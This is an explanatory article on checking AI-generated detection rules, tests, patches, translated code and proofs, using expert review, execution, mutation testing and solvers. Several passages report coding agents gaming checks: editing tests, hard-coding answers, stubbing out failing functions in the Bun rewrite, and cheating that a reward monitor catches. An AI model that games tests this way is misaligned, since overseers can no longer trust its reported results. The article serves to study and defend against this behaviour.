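One expert rejected a rule because "JumpServer runs on port 2222 and not 22". (JumpServer is a gateway for remote logins.) Another pointed out that a rule's message described password guessing over SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins, while the rule itself matched SMB, the protocol Windows uses for file sharing. Log replay would not expose the wrong port, because the rule would not fire. Replay would help with the most common complaint, that rules were too general. For example, one expert thought a rule for an SMB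 attack would fire on many ordinary file transfers.

The experts' verdicts changed as the networks grew from 5 machines to 10 and then 18. On the smallest network, 70% marked the rule as wrong, with an average confidence of 4. In the final scenario, 60% marked the rule as correct, with an average confidence of 3.3. Their comments there tended to address one part of the rule instead of how it fitted the network. The four people with at least three years' experience stayed critical throughout, rejecting rules in 11 of 16 judgements with an average confidence of 4.

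Di Filippo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that less experienced reviewers struggle when there is more context to check. That is plausible, but each scenario had a different rule, and the last one may have been better. If the total was 15 approvals, the two middle rules averaged three each, the same as the first, so the whole increase comes from the last rule. The experts were also no more willing to use the rules on larger networks. When asked whether they would deploy a rule as it stood, they answered "no" more than 70% of the time, at similar rates across the scenarios.

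The study's ten participants are too few for precise percentages, and four of them reported only one year of experience. The models were all open, and none was newer than early 2025, so current models may well write better rules. The study also measured quality by expert opinion and did not run the rules on attack traffic. One participant asked for a tool to measure "detection performance with sample attack PCAPs" (recordings of network traffic).

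### Similarity, opinion and execution

Researchers who build rule-writing systems score them by how similar their rules are to human-written ones, by a model's rating of the rules, and by running the rules on labelled attacks. A system can score well on one measure and badly on another.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used all three in RulePilot, an agent that writes Splunk rules from plain-language descriptions. It breaks the task into steps, writes each step in a simplified intermediate language, and translates the result into Splunk's query language. It then revises the rule using Splunk's syntax checker and the results of running the rule on logs. With GPT-4o, RulePilot takes 78 seconds and costs about 6 cents per rule, compared with 12 seconds and about 1 cent for GPT-4o alone.

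For the similarity test, Wang and colleagues had RulePilot recreate more than 1,600 official Splunk rules from their descriptions. They then compared the wording of the two sets using measures designed for translations and summaries. The largest gain was on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. DeepSeek-V3 scored 24.2 out of 100 alone and 50.2 as part of RulePilot, an improvement of 107.4%. RulePilot's rules therefore shared about twice as much wording with the official rules as DeepSeek-V3's did, which doesn't mean that they caught twice as many attacks.

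An example printed in the paper shows how little wording can reveal. The rules in question should detect an attacker who creates a password for someone's Amazon cloud account and then logs in with it. RulePilot's rule sorts events into rows by name, among other things, and then applies this filter:

```
where eventName="CreateLoginProfile" AND eventName="ConsoleLogin"
```

Each row contains one event name, so no row can satisfy both halves of the filter, and the rule as printed can never fire. Changing `AND` to `OR` would let rows through but barely affect a similarity score. Yet Wang and colleagues present this rule, after expert review, as better than GPT-4o's, which counts the two kinds of event without checking that the login follows the new password. Their criticism of GPT-4o's rule is fair, but the experts missed a fault in RulePilot's rule that a single run on logs of the attack would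 have exposed.

Similarity can also underrate a rule, because two rules can detect the same behaviour through different fields. Cai and colleagues compared the fields, operators and values in SIGMERGE's rules with those in 153 human-written rules, which avoids penalising differences in titles and descriptions. SIGMERGE scored 60.85 out of 100 for exact overlap. No general-purpose model scored above 15, even with examples to follow, but some of their rules may still detect the same behaviour as the human-written ones.

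Cai and colleagues also took SIGMERGE's rules for ten reported attacks and tested them on 200 variants of the malicious commands and 600 harmless lookalikes. The rules missed 12.0% of the malicious commands and flagged 7.17% of the harmless ones. Ordinary activity contains far fewer lookalikes, so the false alarm rate in normal use should be lower. The 12.0% miss rate is harder to interpret because Cai and colleagues used human-written rules to decide which commands counted as malicious, so the test would leave out any attack that both a human rule and SIGMERGE's rule miss.

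A language model's judgment is easier to obtain because it needs neither a reference rule nor logs. *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (Meng, Le and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare rules in pairs and pick the one that better met a written request. The study used 900 requests derived from 300 human-written rules for Splunk, Elastic and Snort. Each request had five candidates: the original human-written rule and four rules that another model generated by different methods. One method was the paper's own, UniRule, which finds existing rules with a similar purpose or logic and gives them to the generating model as examples.

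A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, turned the 9,000 verdicts into a score s for each method. The chance that method i beats method j, counting a tie as half a win, is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Generation without examples scored 0, UniRule 2.11 and the human rules 3.08. The 0.97 difference means a human rule would beat UniRule's about 73% of the time. Human rules ranked highest in all three rule languages, but they had an advantage because the requests described what those rules already did. Their lead was smaller when the request was the rule's original description than when a model had derived the request from the rule.

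Three experts independently judged 270 of the same pairs. They agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 77% to 86% of them and with one another on 81% to 85%. This is good evidence that the model can replace an expert at comparing a rule with a request. The judgments don't show whether the preferred rules catch more attacks, and Meng and colleagues state that they did not measure detection in deployment. For example, a rule that misses `-enc` completely satisfies a request that mentions only `-EncodedCommand`.

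Execution gives the most direct answer. Wang and colleagues ran 61 Atomic Red Team tests on a Windows 10 virtual machine, collected 229,968 log entries and searched them with the generated rules. They grouped the results by tactic, ATT&CK's term for what an attacker is trying to achieve. These are five of the 13 tactics in their results:

| Tactic | RulePilot precision | RulePilot recall | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall |
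|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Credential access | 1.000 | 0.450 | 1.000 | 0.264 |
| Discovery | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.600 | 0.214 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Impact | 0.722 | 0.650 | 0.594 | 0.731 |

The rules for credential access, the theft of passwords and similar secrets, raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the malicious activity. A team that looked only at precision would approve them. For privilege escalation, where an attacker gains extra rights on a machine, recall was 0.214. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the input. One description covered how attackers start a legitimate program in a suspended state and insert their own code, but not what traces this leaves in the logs, so the model had little to build a rule from.

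RulePilot did better than GPT-4o alone on most tactics, but its recall was lower on impact, the tactic that covers damage such as destroying data. The 61 tests were spread across 13 tactics, fewer than five per tactic on average, so small differences between tactics mean little. Wang and colleagues attribute much of RulePilot's lead to its use of feedback from logs. To find out how well its rules work on new attacks, a team would need to test them on simulations the agent had not seen while revising them.

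### The attacks and machines that a simulation leaves out

Some attacks are hard to simulate. Cai and colleagues reproduced attacks from ten published reports, and SIGMERGE wrote a valid rule for each one. Eight of the ten rules detected their attack, though with only ten cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The rule for Gootloader, a type of malware, failed because its conditions were too strict. In the other failure, the reported command for ProxyShell, an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers, depended on a particular environment and would not run on the test machine. That result is almost no evidence for or against the rule, so a pipeline should record such cases as untested, not as passes or failures.

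The test machine may also keep better logs than the machines the rule will protect. Wang and colleagues collected system and PowerShell logs as well as records from Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that logs activity in detail. On a company laptop without Sysmon or command-line logging, a Defender rule that passed the simulation would raise no alert during a real attack.

Running the simulation on live machines solves this problem, because the test uses the company's own logs, field names and exclusions. A live test would also expose a wrong port number, as would a test on an accurate copy of the network. But some attacks are too harmful to run this way. For example, a realistic test of the Defender rule would remove part of a working server's antivirus software. Teams can use a harmless stand-in, such as a command that prints the suspicious text without acting on it, but this checks only that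 the rule matches the text.

Even tests on live machines cover only the attacks that someone thought to stage. A library of scripted attacks contains known techniques, usually in one or two forms each, so a high pass rate is better evidence about well-documented attacks than about new ones. Adding variants helps if the person writing them knows of forms that the rule's author overlooked.

Tests can also repeat the rule's mistakes. According to Magonia's *A Five Year Retrospective on Detection as Code*, teams sometimes write the test after the rule and fit it to the rule's logic instead of the original report of the attack. Magonia recommends that teams first carry out the attack in a safe environment, then examine the logs it leaves, and only then write the rule. This also shows them early on whether a log or field is missing. But if an analyst misreads the report and simulates the wrong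 behaviour, the rule will reliably detect that behaviour instead of what the attackers did.

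## Test suites written by models

A test runs a program on an input and compares the result with an expected answer. The source of that answer is called an oracle, and it can be a specification, a trusted program, a labelled dataset or a person. A language model can write hundreds of tests in a few minutes, but they still need an oracle. Software engineers call the difficulty of supplying the expected answers the oracle problem. If the model supplies them and has misunderstood the task, its tests will accept code that makes the same mistake.

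Suppose a company grades its customer records from 1 to 5 by sensitivity. It tells a model that support staff may open records below level 3 and that administrators may open any record. The model writes this check:

```python
def may_open(role, level):
    return role == "admin" or level <= 3
```

The symbol `<=` means "at most", so support staff can open every level 3 record as well. The model then writes three tests:

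```python
assert may_open("admin", 5) == True
assert may_open("support", 3) == True
assert may_open("support", 4) == False
```

All three tests pass. The second is worse than no test because it records the fault as required behaviour. If someone later corrects `<=` to `<`, that test will fail and make the correction look like a bug.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 accepted changes to the open-source projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and planted small faults that the projects' own tests did not catch. A model then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the model's tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, like the second test above. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed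 the fault. Most of the rest passed on both versions or failed on both.

The usual way of generating tests makes this worse, because the tool is designed on the assumption that a new test that fails is wrong, and either has the model rewrite it or discards it. Charoosaei and colleagues allowed six rounds of rewriting and then kept the tests that still failed, which existing tools would have discarded. These tests include every one that revealed a fault.

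After several changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the bad tests still passed only on the faulty code. These figures apply to code that is already wrong in a way the existing tests miss, so they do not measure the share of bad tests in an ordinary project.

### Expected answers from another source

One remedy is to have a separate author write the tests from the specification, without seeing the code. However, *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a review, found that 60% of 20 approaches to generating expected answers put the code of the method under test into the prompt.

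*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models wrote expected answers for ten real bugs in a Java library, using only a plain-language requirement for each and without seeing the code. Their answers agreed with the requirement more often than with the program. But the researchers had written each requirement after comparing the buggy code with its fix, so it addressed the exact point where the program went wrong, which ordinary requirements often don't do. A second model can also misread a phrase such as "below level 3" in the same way as the first.

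A property-based test replaces individual examples with a statement that must hold for every input, such as "nobody except an administrator can open a record at level 3 or above". A tool generates hundreds of inputs and looks for one that breaks the statement. It would quickly try a support worker with a level 3 record, and `may_open` would fail the test. With five levels the tool can try every combination, but in a larger program random inputs may miss a rare combination that breaks the statement. A mathematical proof, where feasible, covers every input.

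A metamorphic test changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should, so writing one takes less knowledge of the right answer. For example, raising a record's sensitivity should never turn a refusal into permission. `may_open` passes this test because its boundary is wrong by the same amount for every record. But the test would catch an error that arises if the company adds levels up to 10 and the program stores them as text. Text comparison starts with the first character, so "9" counts as more than "3" but "10" counts as less. Support staff would be refused a level 9 record, then allowed to open it if its level were raised to 10.

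A differential test runs the new program alongside a trusted older one and reports every input on which their outputs differ. If the company's previous system refused support staff at level 3, this test would expose the fault without anyone specifying the expected output. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automatic vulnerability repair, describes tools that test patches this way using fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Someone still has to decide which differences are intended, and the test misses any fault that both programs share.

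Security teams could use differential tests when they move rules between SIEMs. They can run the old and new versions of a rule over the same logs. A renamed field will show up as a missing match, provided the logs contain events the rule should match.

The most useful tests for detection rules are variants of an attack. Replacing `-EncodedCommand` with `-enc` doesn't change what PowerShell does, so it shouldn't change whether a rule fires. Checking that the result stays the same is a form of metamorphic testing. A model can generate dozens of such variants, but the pipeline has to run each one to confirm that it still works as an attack. Otherwise it may penalise a rule for not firing on a command that does nothing.

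### Attacking the patch

Iranmanesh and colleagues automated this search for software patches. An old flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, shows why it is needed. A malicious archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, and the library would write it outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that each file's full path starts with the folder's path. This blocked `../escape.txt`, but if the folder was `/tmp/x/target`, an attacker could still write to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, because that path starts with the same characters. The maintainers closed the gap in 2025 by requiring a separator after the folder's name. Between the two fixes, a test that replayed the reported attack would have passed.

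The system that Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, describe works in rounds:

1. One agent writes an attack that works on the vulnerable program.
2. A second agent changes the program until the attack fails.
3. The first agent looks for a different attack on the same weakness in the patched program.
4. If it finds one, that attack joins the list the patch has to block, and the second agent tries again.

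A separate program, rather than the two agents themselves, determines whether each agent has succeeded. It runs every attack and records it as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, so that a failed build doesn't count as a successful patch.

In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, the attacking agent found a new working attack in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the first one. Iranmanesh and colleagues scored the final patches on attacks that neither agent had seen. The patches blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the official fixes stop, compared with 78.1% when Claude Code wrote a patch in a single pass. The extra rounds helped more with attacks that still work after the official fix, where the share blocked rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. The final patches still missed about 15% of the attacks that the official fixes stop. An attacking agent that finds nothing new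 may also just have run out of attempts.

The same loop would suit detection rules. One agent would rewrite an attack until it worked without raising an alert, and another would broaden the rule to catch it. Each round would also need to replay ordinary logs against the rule, because the second agent could otherwise catch every variant by making the rule alert on everything.

### Planting faults to test the tests

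A team with a thousand generated tests needs to know whether they would catch anything. Mutation testing measures this by planting small faults, called mutants, and running the tests on each faulty version. As *Test vs Mutant* (2026) defines it, the mutation score is the fraction of mutants that make at least one test fail:

score = mutants caught / mutants planted

The corrected access check, `role == "admin" or level < 3`, might have three tests: an administrator can open level 5, support staff can open level 1, and support staff cannot open level 5.

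| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| `level < 3` becomes `level <= 3` | Missed |
| `level < 3` becomes `level < 2` | Missed |
| `level < 3` becomes `level > 3` | Caught |
| `or` becomes `and` | Caught |
| `==` becomes `!=` | Caught |
| `level < 3` becomes `level <= 2` | Missed |

The score is 3/6, or 50%. The first two misses reveal a real gap in the suite, which has no tests near the boundary. Adding tests for support staff at levels 2 and 3 catches both and raises the score to 5/6, or 83%.

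The score can't go any higher. For whole numbers, "below 3" and "at most 2" mean the same thing, so the last mutant isn't a fault and no test can catch it. Equivalent mutants, as engineers call these, lower the score of a good suite, and people waste time trying to write tests for them. No program can identify all of them. Charoosaei and colleagues worked around this by keeping only mutants that a model could write a test to expose, but this also removes real faults that are hard to expose.

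A high mutation score does not protect against the oracle problem. The three tests that the model wrote for its faulty `<= 3` version would score 5/5, catching changes to `<`, to either neighbouring number, to `or` and to `==`. But the change to `<` produces the correct program, so the tests would reject the fix. Mutation testing measures how well a suite detects changes to the program's current behaviour, and someone has to check separately that this behaviour is right.

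*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that companies have found mutation testing hard to adopt, and presents ACH, a system Meta has deployed on its own software. Engineers describe a concern in words, a model turns it into realistic faults, and ACH generates tests that catch them. This suits security work, where "support staff must not see sensitive records" is a more useful starting point than swapping symbols at random. Because engineers have to name the concern, ACH doesn't help with one that nobody has thought of.

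### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Researchers call a patch plausible if it compiles, stops the known failure and passes the existing tests. *PatchIsland* (2026) points out that a patch may do this by suppressing the symptom, for instance by removing an important function. The underlying defect may also remain reachable by another path through the program, according to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026).

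Most of the measurements come from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects. An AI agent gets the description of an issue and writes a patch, which counts as a success if it passes the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. Several groups have gone back to the successful patches with stronger tests:

- *UTBoost* (2025) generated additional tests and found that 170 of 599 passing patches (28.4%) were wrong in the Lite version of the benchmark, and 92 of 584 (15.7%) in the Verified version.
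- *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) looked for inputs on which the agent's patch and the developers' fix behave differently. It estimated that 11.0% of passing patches were wrong. Half of the 22 incorrect patches it identified passed every test the developers had written.
- *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote tests for code the existing ones never ran, then generated wrong patches that still passed and added tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, or 19.8%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026).

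These figures suggest that between 11% and 28% of passing patches were wrong, though the studies used different patches and tests. A case from Django, a web framework, shows how a wrong patch can pass. One issue called for a change to `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to display. That change also affects `urlize()`, which processes web addresses. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch that changed `escape()` but not `urlize()`. It passed because the developers' tests checked only the output of `escape()`.

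Stronger tests can also reject correct work. Before publication, SWE-ABS inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the developers' fix, and revised or removed those tests. OpenAI notes that developers' own tests, when written to confirm one particular change, can also be too strict for judging other solutions. When a gate rejects an artifact, somebody may need to check the test as well as the artifact.

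Experienced maintainers were stricter than any of these test suites. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, The Decoder reports. Maintainers also turn down working code that doesn't fit their project, so some of the rejected patches may have been correct. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, and newer agents may do better.

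### Models that satisfy the tests without doing the task

The patches above may be honest mistakes, but coding agents also find ways to pass tests without solving the problem. The ImpossibleBench benchmark alters programming tasks so that no legitimate solution can pass. According to *Truthgate* (2026), frontier models often pass anyway by editing the tests, writing special cases for them, or redefining equality so that every comparison succeeds.

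Agents can pass the tests they see without building a working program, even when the task is possible. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents 30 large programming jobs, from text parsers to operating system kernels. The agents can see tests of individual features but not a second set that uses the features together. Some agents stored the visible tests' answers in a lookup table instead of building the program. Others built each feature separately, and the features did not work together.

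Making the tests read-only stops agents from editing them, and hidden tests make a lookup table useless. But *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found that such hardening is not enough. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, trains them by rewarding patches that pass tests. It had already removed later commits from the project histories, since those can reveal the fix, and had cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. In this hardened environment, attempts that tampered with the test answers passed less often than average. But the 4.3% of attempts that looked for an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

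The team then added a monitor that examines each attempt's commands, file edits and network access, and reduces the reward for suspicious behaviour. These are the averages on three versions of SWE-bench:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Total passed | 68.79% | 61.09% |

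Anyone who looked only at the total would have chosen the model that cheated more. The improvement is large, but the monitor used in training also produced the scores, so any form of cheating it didn't detect would count as a clean pass. The Qwen Team tries to limit this by having an AI reviewer search recent attempts for new ways of cheating and add them to the monitor.

The team argues from results like these that checking code has become harder than writing it. Every test only approximates what people want, and training a model against a fixed test teaches it to exploit the difference between the two. The team concludes that no fixed check stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep strengthening their checks.

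This argument is strongest for training, where a model makes a vast number of attempts and is rewarded for each success. A security team that only uses a finished model puts less pressure on its tests. But an agent that revises a rule until it passes is also searching for whatever will pass the tests, and the model may have learned to do this in training. At a minimum, the team should keep some tests that the agent can neither see nor change.

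### Bun's million lines

A strong existing test suite avoids much of this trouble, because its expected answers don't come from the model. The best-documented case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and is downloaded 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that the translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The resulting change added about a million lines. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

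Nobody read all of the translated Bun code. Bun's tests could check it without being translated themselves, because they are written in TypeScript and run Bun from the outside. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor, because it let the suite define what any version of Bun must do. On Debian Linux, the suite made 1,386,826 checks in 60,624 tests, covering results, error messages, memory leaks and behavior under heavy load. Sumner merged the translation only after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. No test had been deleted or skipped, and Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

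The team also used checks other than the test suite. Sumner first tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. Two other instances of Claude reviewed each change, and Sumner read much of the code alongside the original. Early on, this review caught Claude gaming an instruction to get the code to compile by replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Claude stopped doing this after Sumner gave the reviewers a stricter rule. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing Bun's parsers around the clock. By July the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes.

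By then the team also knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. This is a simplified version of one:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected)          // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)  // Rust
```

The call inside the brackets adds a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page during development. Zig always makes that call, but Rust omits the whole line from release builds, so the refresh worked in debug builds and sometimes broke for users. In another case, Claude had left in a placeholder value of 64, which cut the number of filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Large projects reached the limit and crashed. The same change exposed an old counting error that Claude had copied from the Zig version.

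More faults appeared after the stable release, Bun 1.4.0, in the summer of 2026. Bun's release notes for version 1.4.1 list 202 fixes, at least 15 of them labeled as fixes for regressions in 1.4.0. One regression made short time limits on web requests expire too early. The notes don't separate translation errors from those introduced by 1.4.0's many new features.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, objects to relying on the suite at all, asking why a suite that let so many bugs through in the old code should be trusted with a million new lines that nobody has reviewed. Kelley has an interest in the matter, and Sumner did review some of the code, but the objection is fair. The suite had missed memory errors for years. In the new version, the Rust compiler prevents many of these errors, except in the 4% of the code marked "unsafe", where it relaxes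 its checks. The suite was mainly meant to detect changes in behaviour, which is easier than finding every bug, and it still missed at least 19 such changes.

The faults that Sumner describes in detail were all easy to notice: a crash, a broken page refresh and a stray letter on the screen. The lack of user complaints about most of the program is good evidence that it works, but much weaker evidence that it is secure. Version 1.4.1 also changed an insecure default that could make Bun check a website's certificate against a name supplied by a user. A test suite that checks for changes in behaviour will pass an insecure setting that stays the same.

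Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on the new version, found it more reliable for its purposes than the last Zig release. Prisma still thinks the unsafe code needs an audit and the translated code needs review.

Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that repeating the rewrite takes an engineer who knows the code well, an extremely thorough test suite and a large budget. Few security teams have such a suite for their rules or access settings. They can come closest when they convert rules or settings that already work, because the old version supplies the expected results, but a rule for a new attack has no old version.

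## Mathematical proof for configurations and code

Even a test suite as large as Bun's checks only a tiny share of the inputs a proof can cover. Proofs about ordinary programs used to take experts years, but a computer can often settle a question about firewall rules or access policies in seconds because they are already close to logical formulas.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A firewall or access policy allows or denies each request based on a few fields, such as the requester, the resource and the port. A program can translate the rules into a formula that is true for every request they allow and false for all others. A solver looks for values that make a formula true, or shows that none exist. Policy tools often use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which can reason about numbers, text and address ranges.

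Suppose a company keeps its public web servers and one database in the same address range. It asks a model for firewall rules that let anyone on the internet reach the web servers but not the database, whose address is 10.0.5.20. The model writes:

```
1  allow  from anywhere  to 10.0.5.0/24
2  deny   from anywhere  to 10.0.5.20
3  deny   everything else
```

The range in rule 1 covers the 256 addresses from 10.0.5.0 to 10.0.5.255. This firewall, like many, applies the first rule that matches and ignores the rest. Rule 1 matches every packet addressed to the database, so the firewall never applies rule 2, the line meant to protect it. A hurried reviewer may well approve the rules because that line is there. The formula for what these rules allow is just "the destination is in 10.0.5.0/24".

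The company's own machines all have addresses in 10.0.0.0/8, so the team asks the solver:

```
Find a source, destination and port such that
    destination is in 10.0.5.0/24       (the firewall allows it)
    and destination = 10.0.5.20         (it reaches the database)
    and source is not in 10.0.0.0/8     (it comes from outside)
```

The solver answers with a counterexample:

```
satisfiable
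source = 203.0.113.9, destination = 10.0.5.20, port = 5432
```

If the first two rules swap places, the formula becomes "the destination is in 10.0.5.0/24 and is not 10.0.5.20". The solver now returns "unsatisfiable", because no destination can both be and not be 10.0.5.20. Reaching the same conclusion by testing all 2^80 combinations of source, destination and port would take 38 million years at a billion tests per second.

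A pipeline can return the counterexample to the model and prompt it to fix the rules, as it does with a parser's error message. It must then also check whether the firewall blocks any packet addressed to a web server, because rules that block all traffic would pass the first check.

Amazon's Zelkova applies this method to cloud access policies. In Amazon's policy language the order of the rules makes no difference, because one matching deny overrides every allow. If A1, A2 and so on stand for the conditions of the allow rules, and D1, D2 and so on for those of the deny rules, then:

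allowed = (A1 or A2 or …) and not (D1 or D2 or …)

Mistakes in access policies often come from wildcards. For example, a rule that allows access to `payroll*` also covers a folder called `payroll-backup`. Amazon's Access Analyzer uses Zelkova to warn customers when outsiders can reach their data. Zelkova can also compare a new policy with an old one by searching for a request that only the new one allows.

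The open-source tool Batfish reads the configuration files of routers and firewalls, works out which routes the devices would choose, and searches for packets that would end up where they shouldn't. Engineers can run it before they change any device. Its answers depend on how accurately it models the behavior of each manufacturer's equipment.

Researchers have begun to use solvers to check policies that language models write. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025), the models received lists of requests to allow or deny, and a solver checked each request against the resulting policy. This is closer to testing than to proof, since a policy could handle every listed request correctly and still give everyone else access. The researchers also measured whether a model's policy was more or less permissive than a correct one. This would reveal the extra access,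 but a team that needs a new policy has no correct one to compare it with.

An administrator who never wrote down what a policy should allow may still recognise a mistake when shown what it does allow. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) presents PolicySummarizer, which calculates the exact set of allowed requests and then uses a language model to simplify the description for people to read. On 746 policies from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, its summaries averaged 0.93 for similarity, 2.7 times as good as an existing method. However, the simplification is not proven correct, so a summary could omit a critical permission.

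### Proofs that nobody has to trust

Programs are harder to verify than policies because they contain loops and store data, so a solver often needs help. A machine-checked proof has four parts: the program, a specification of what must be true, a series of steps showing that the program meets the specification, and a checker that confirms each step is valid.

Here are a specification and a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program repeats the mistake in the earlier access check, which let support staff open level 3 records:

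```dafny
method MayOpen(admin: bool, level: int) returns (ok: bool)
  ensures ok == (admin || level < 3)
{
  ok := admin || level <= 3;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, which requires the answer to be yes exactly when the person is an administrator or the record is below level 3. The program passed the model's own tests, but Dafny rejects it because the code and the specification disagree at level 3.

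Dafny's solver can handle short programs like this one. For larger programs, a model can write out the proof in a language such as Rocq or Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Checking with the kernel instead of a second model also avoids the risk that the second model would misunderstand the task in the same way as the first.

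A model could still get an invalid proof accepted by exploiting a bug in the kernel. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people now consider this possibility when a new Lean proof appears. A model could also add an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. A pipeline can guard against this by automatically listing the axioms and rejecting any that nobody has approved.

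### Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Nobody wrote the specifications by hand. All the libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software, so each already had at least one harness, a short program that passes generated input to the library.

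*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project turned each harness into a theorem. The pipeline compiles the harness and the library into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design, and adds checks that make the program crash on any invalid memory access. It then combines the program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem to be proved, which is that the program never crashes. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq's kernel checks it. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

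When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version instead. A patch can most easily stop a program crashing by removing most of what the program does, so the pipeline penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for audit. Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that fuzzing is unlikely to reach because they only appear with inputs of tens of megabytes.

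The theorems cover 239 harnesses and establish that, for any input under 64 MB, the program will end normally, with no invalid memory access or failed assertion. Some harnesses also compress data, decompress it and check that it is unchanged, and their theorems prove that this check succeeds. Without such a check, a library could return wrong answers and still satisfy its theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the model assumes a fixed memory budget and a program that does one thing at a time.

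Each theorem also applies only to the RISC-V program. Most servers use other processors, and compiling the same source code for them produces different machine code. The proof is still good evidence about the source code, and proofs for other processors are being developed. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof of this kind for x86, the design used in most PCs.

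A larger gap is that each theorem covers only the way its harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library they wrote to read data in chunks. Its read function limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the amount left. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end and may expose other data in memory. The harness reads only once, so the proof succeeds despite the bug.

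The harnesses Anthropic and Theorem used for 29 of the libraries with published proofs called 22.1% of the available functions on average. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the figure was 6.5%. Lim and colleagues built broader harnesses that allow calls in any legal order and cover 89.3% of the functions on average. They have released these as open challenges because the proofs will be harder, since each has to hold after any sequence of earlier calls. Fuzzing with the broader harnesses has already exposed new bugs.

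Anthropic's project took a few weeks, while experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that the seL4 proof covers about 8,700 lines of C and shows that they do exactly what their specification requires on every input. Never crashing is a much weaker property, so comparing the times exaggerates the gain. Even so, the experts verified only about two lines per working day, which would have been too slow for almost any open-source library.

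### Specifications that prove too little

Somebody has to read the specification, even though nobody needs to read 180 million lines of proof. If the `ensures` line in the Dafny example were `admin ==> ok`, meaning that administrators always get in, the specification would be too weak, because Dafny would accept both the faulty program and one that lets everybody open everything.

A vacuous specification rules out nothing at all:

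```dafny
method MayOpen(admin: bool, level: int) returns (ok: bool)
  requires level < 1 && level > 5
  ensures ok == (admin || level < 3)
{
  ok := true;
}
```

The `requires` line limits the guarantee to levels both below 1 and above 5. No such level exists, so no program can violate the guarantee, and Dafny accepts even a program that opens every record to everyone. Dafny would report an error only if other verified code called the method.

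Models make this mistake in practice. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false statement became provable.

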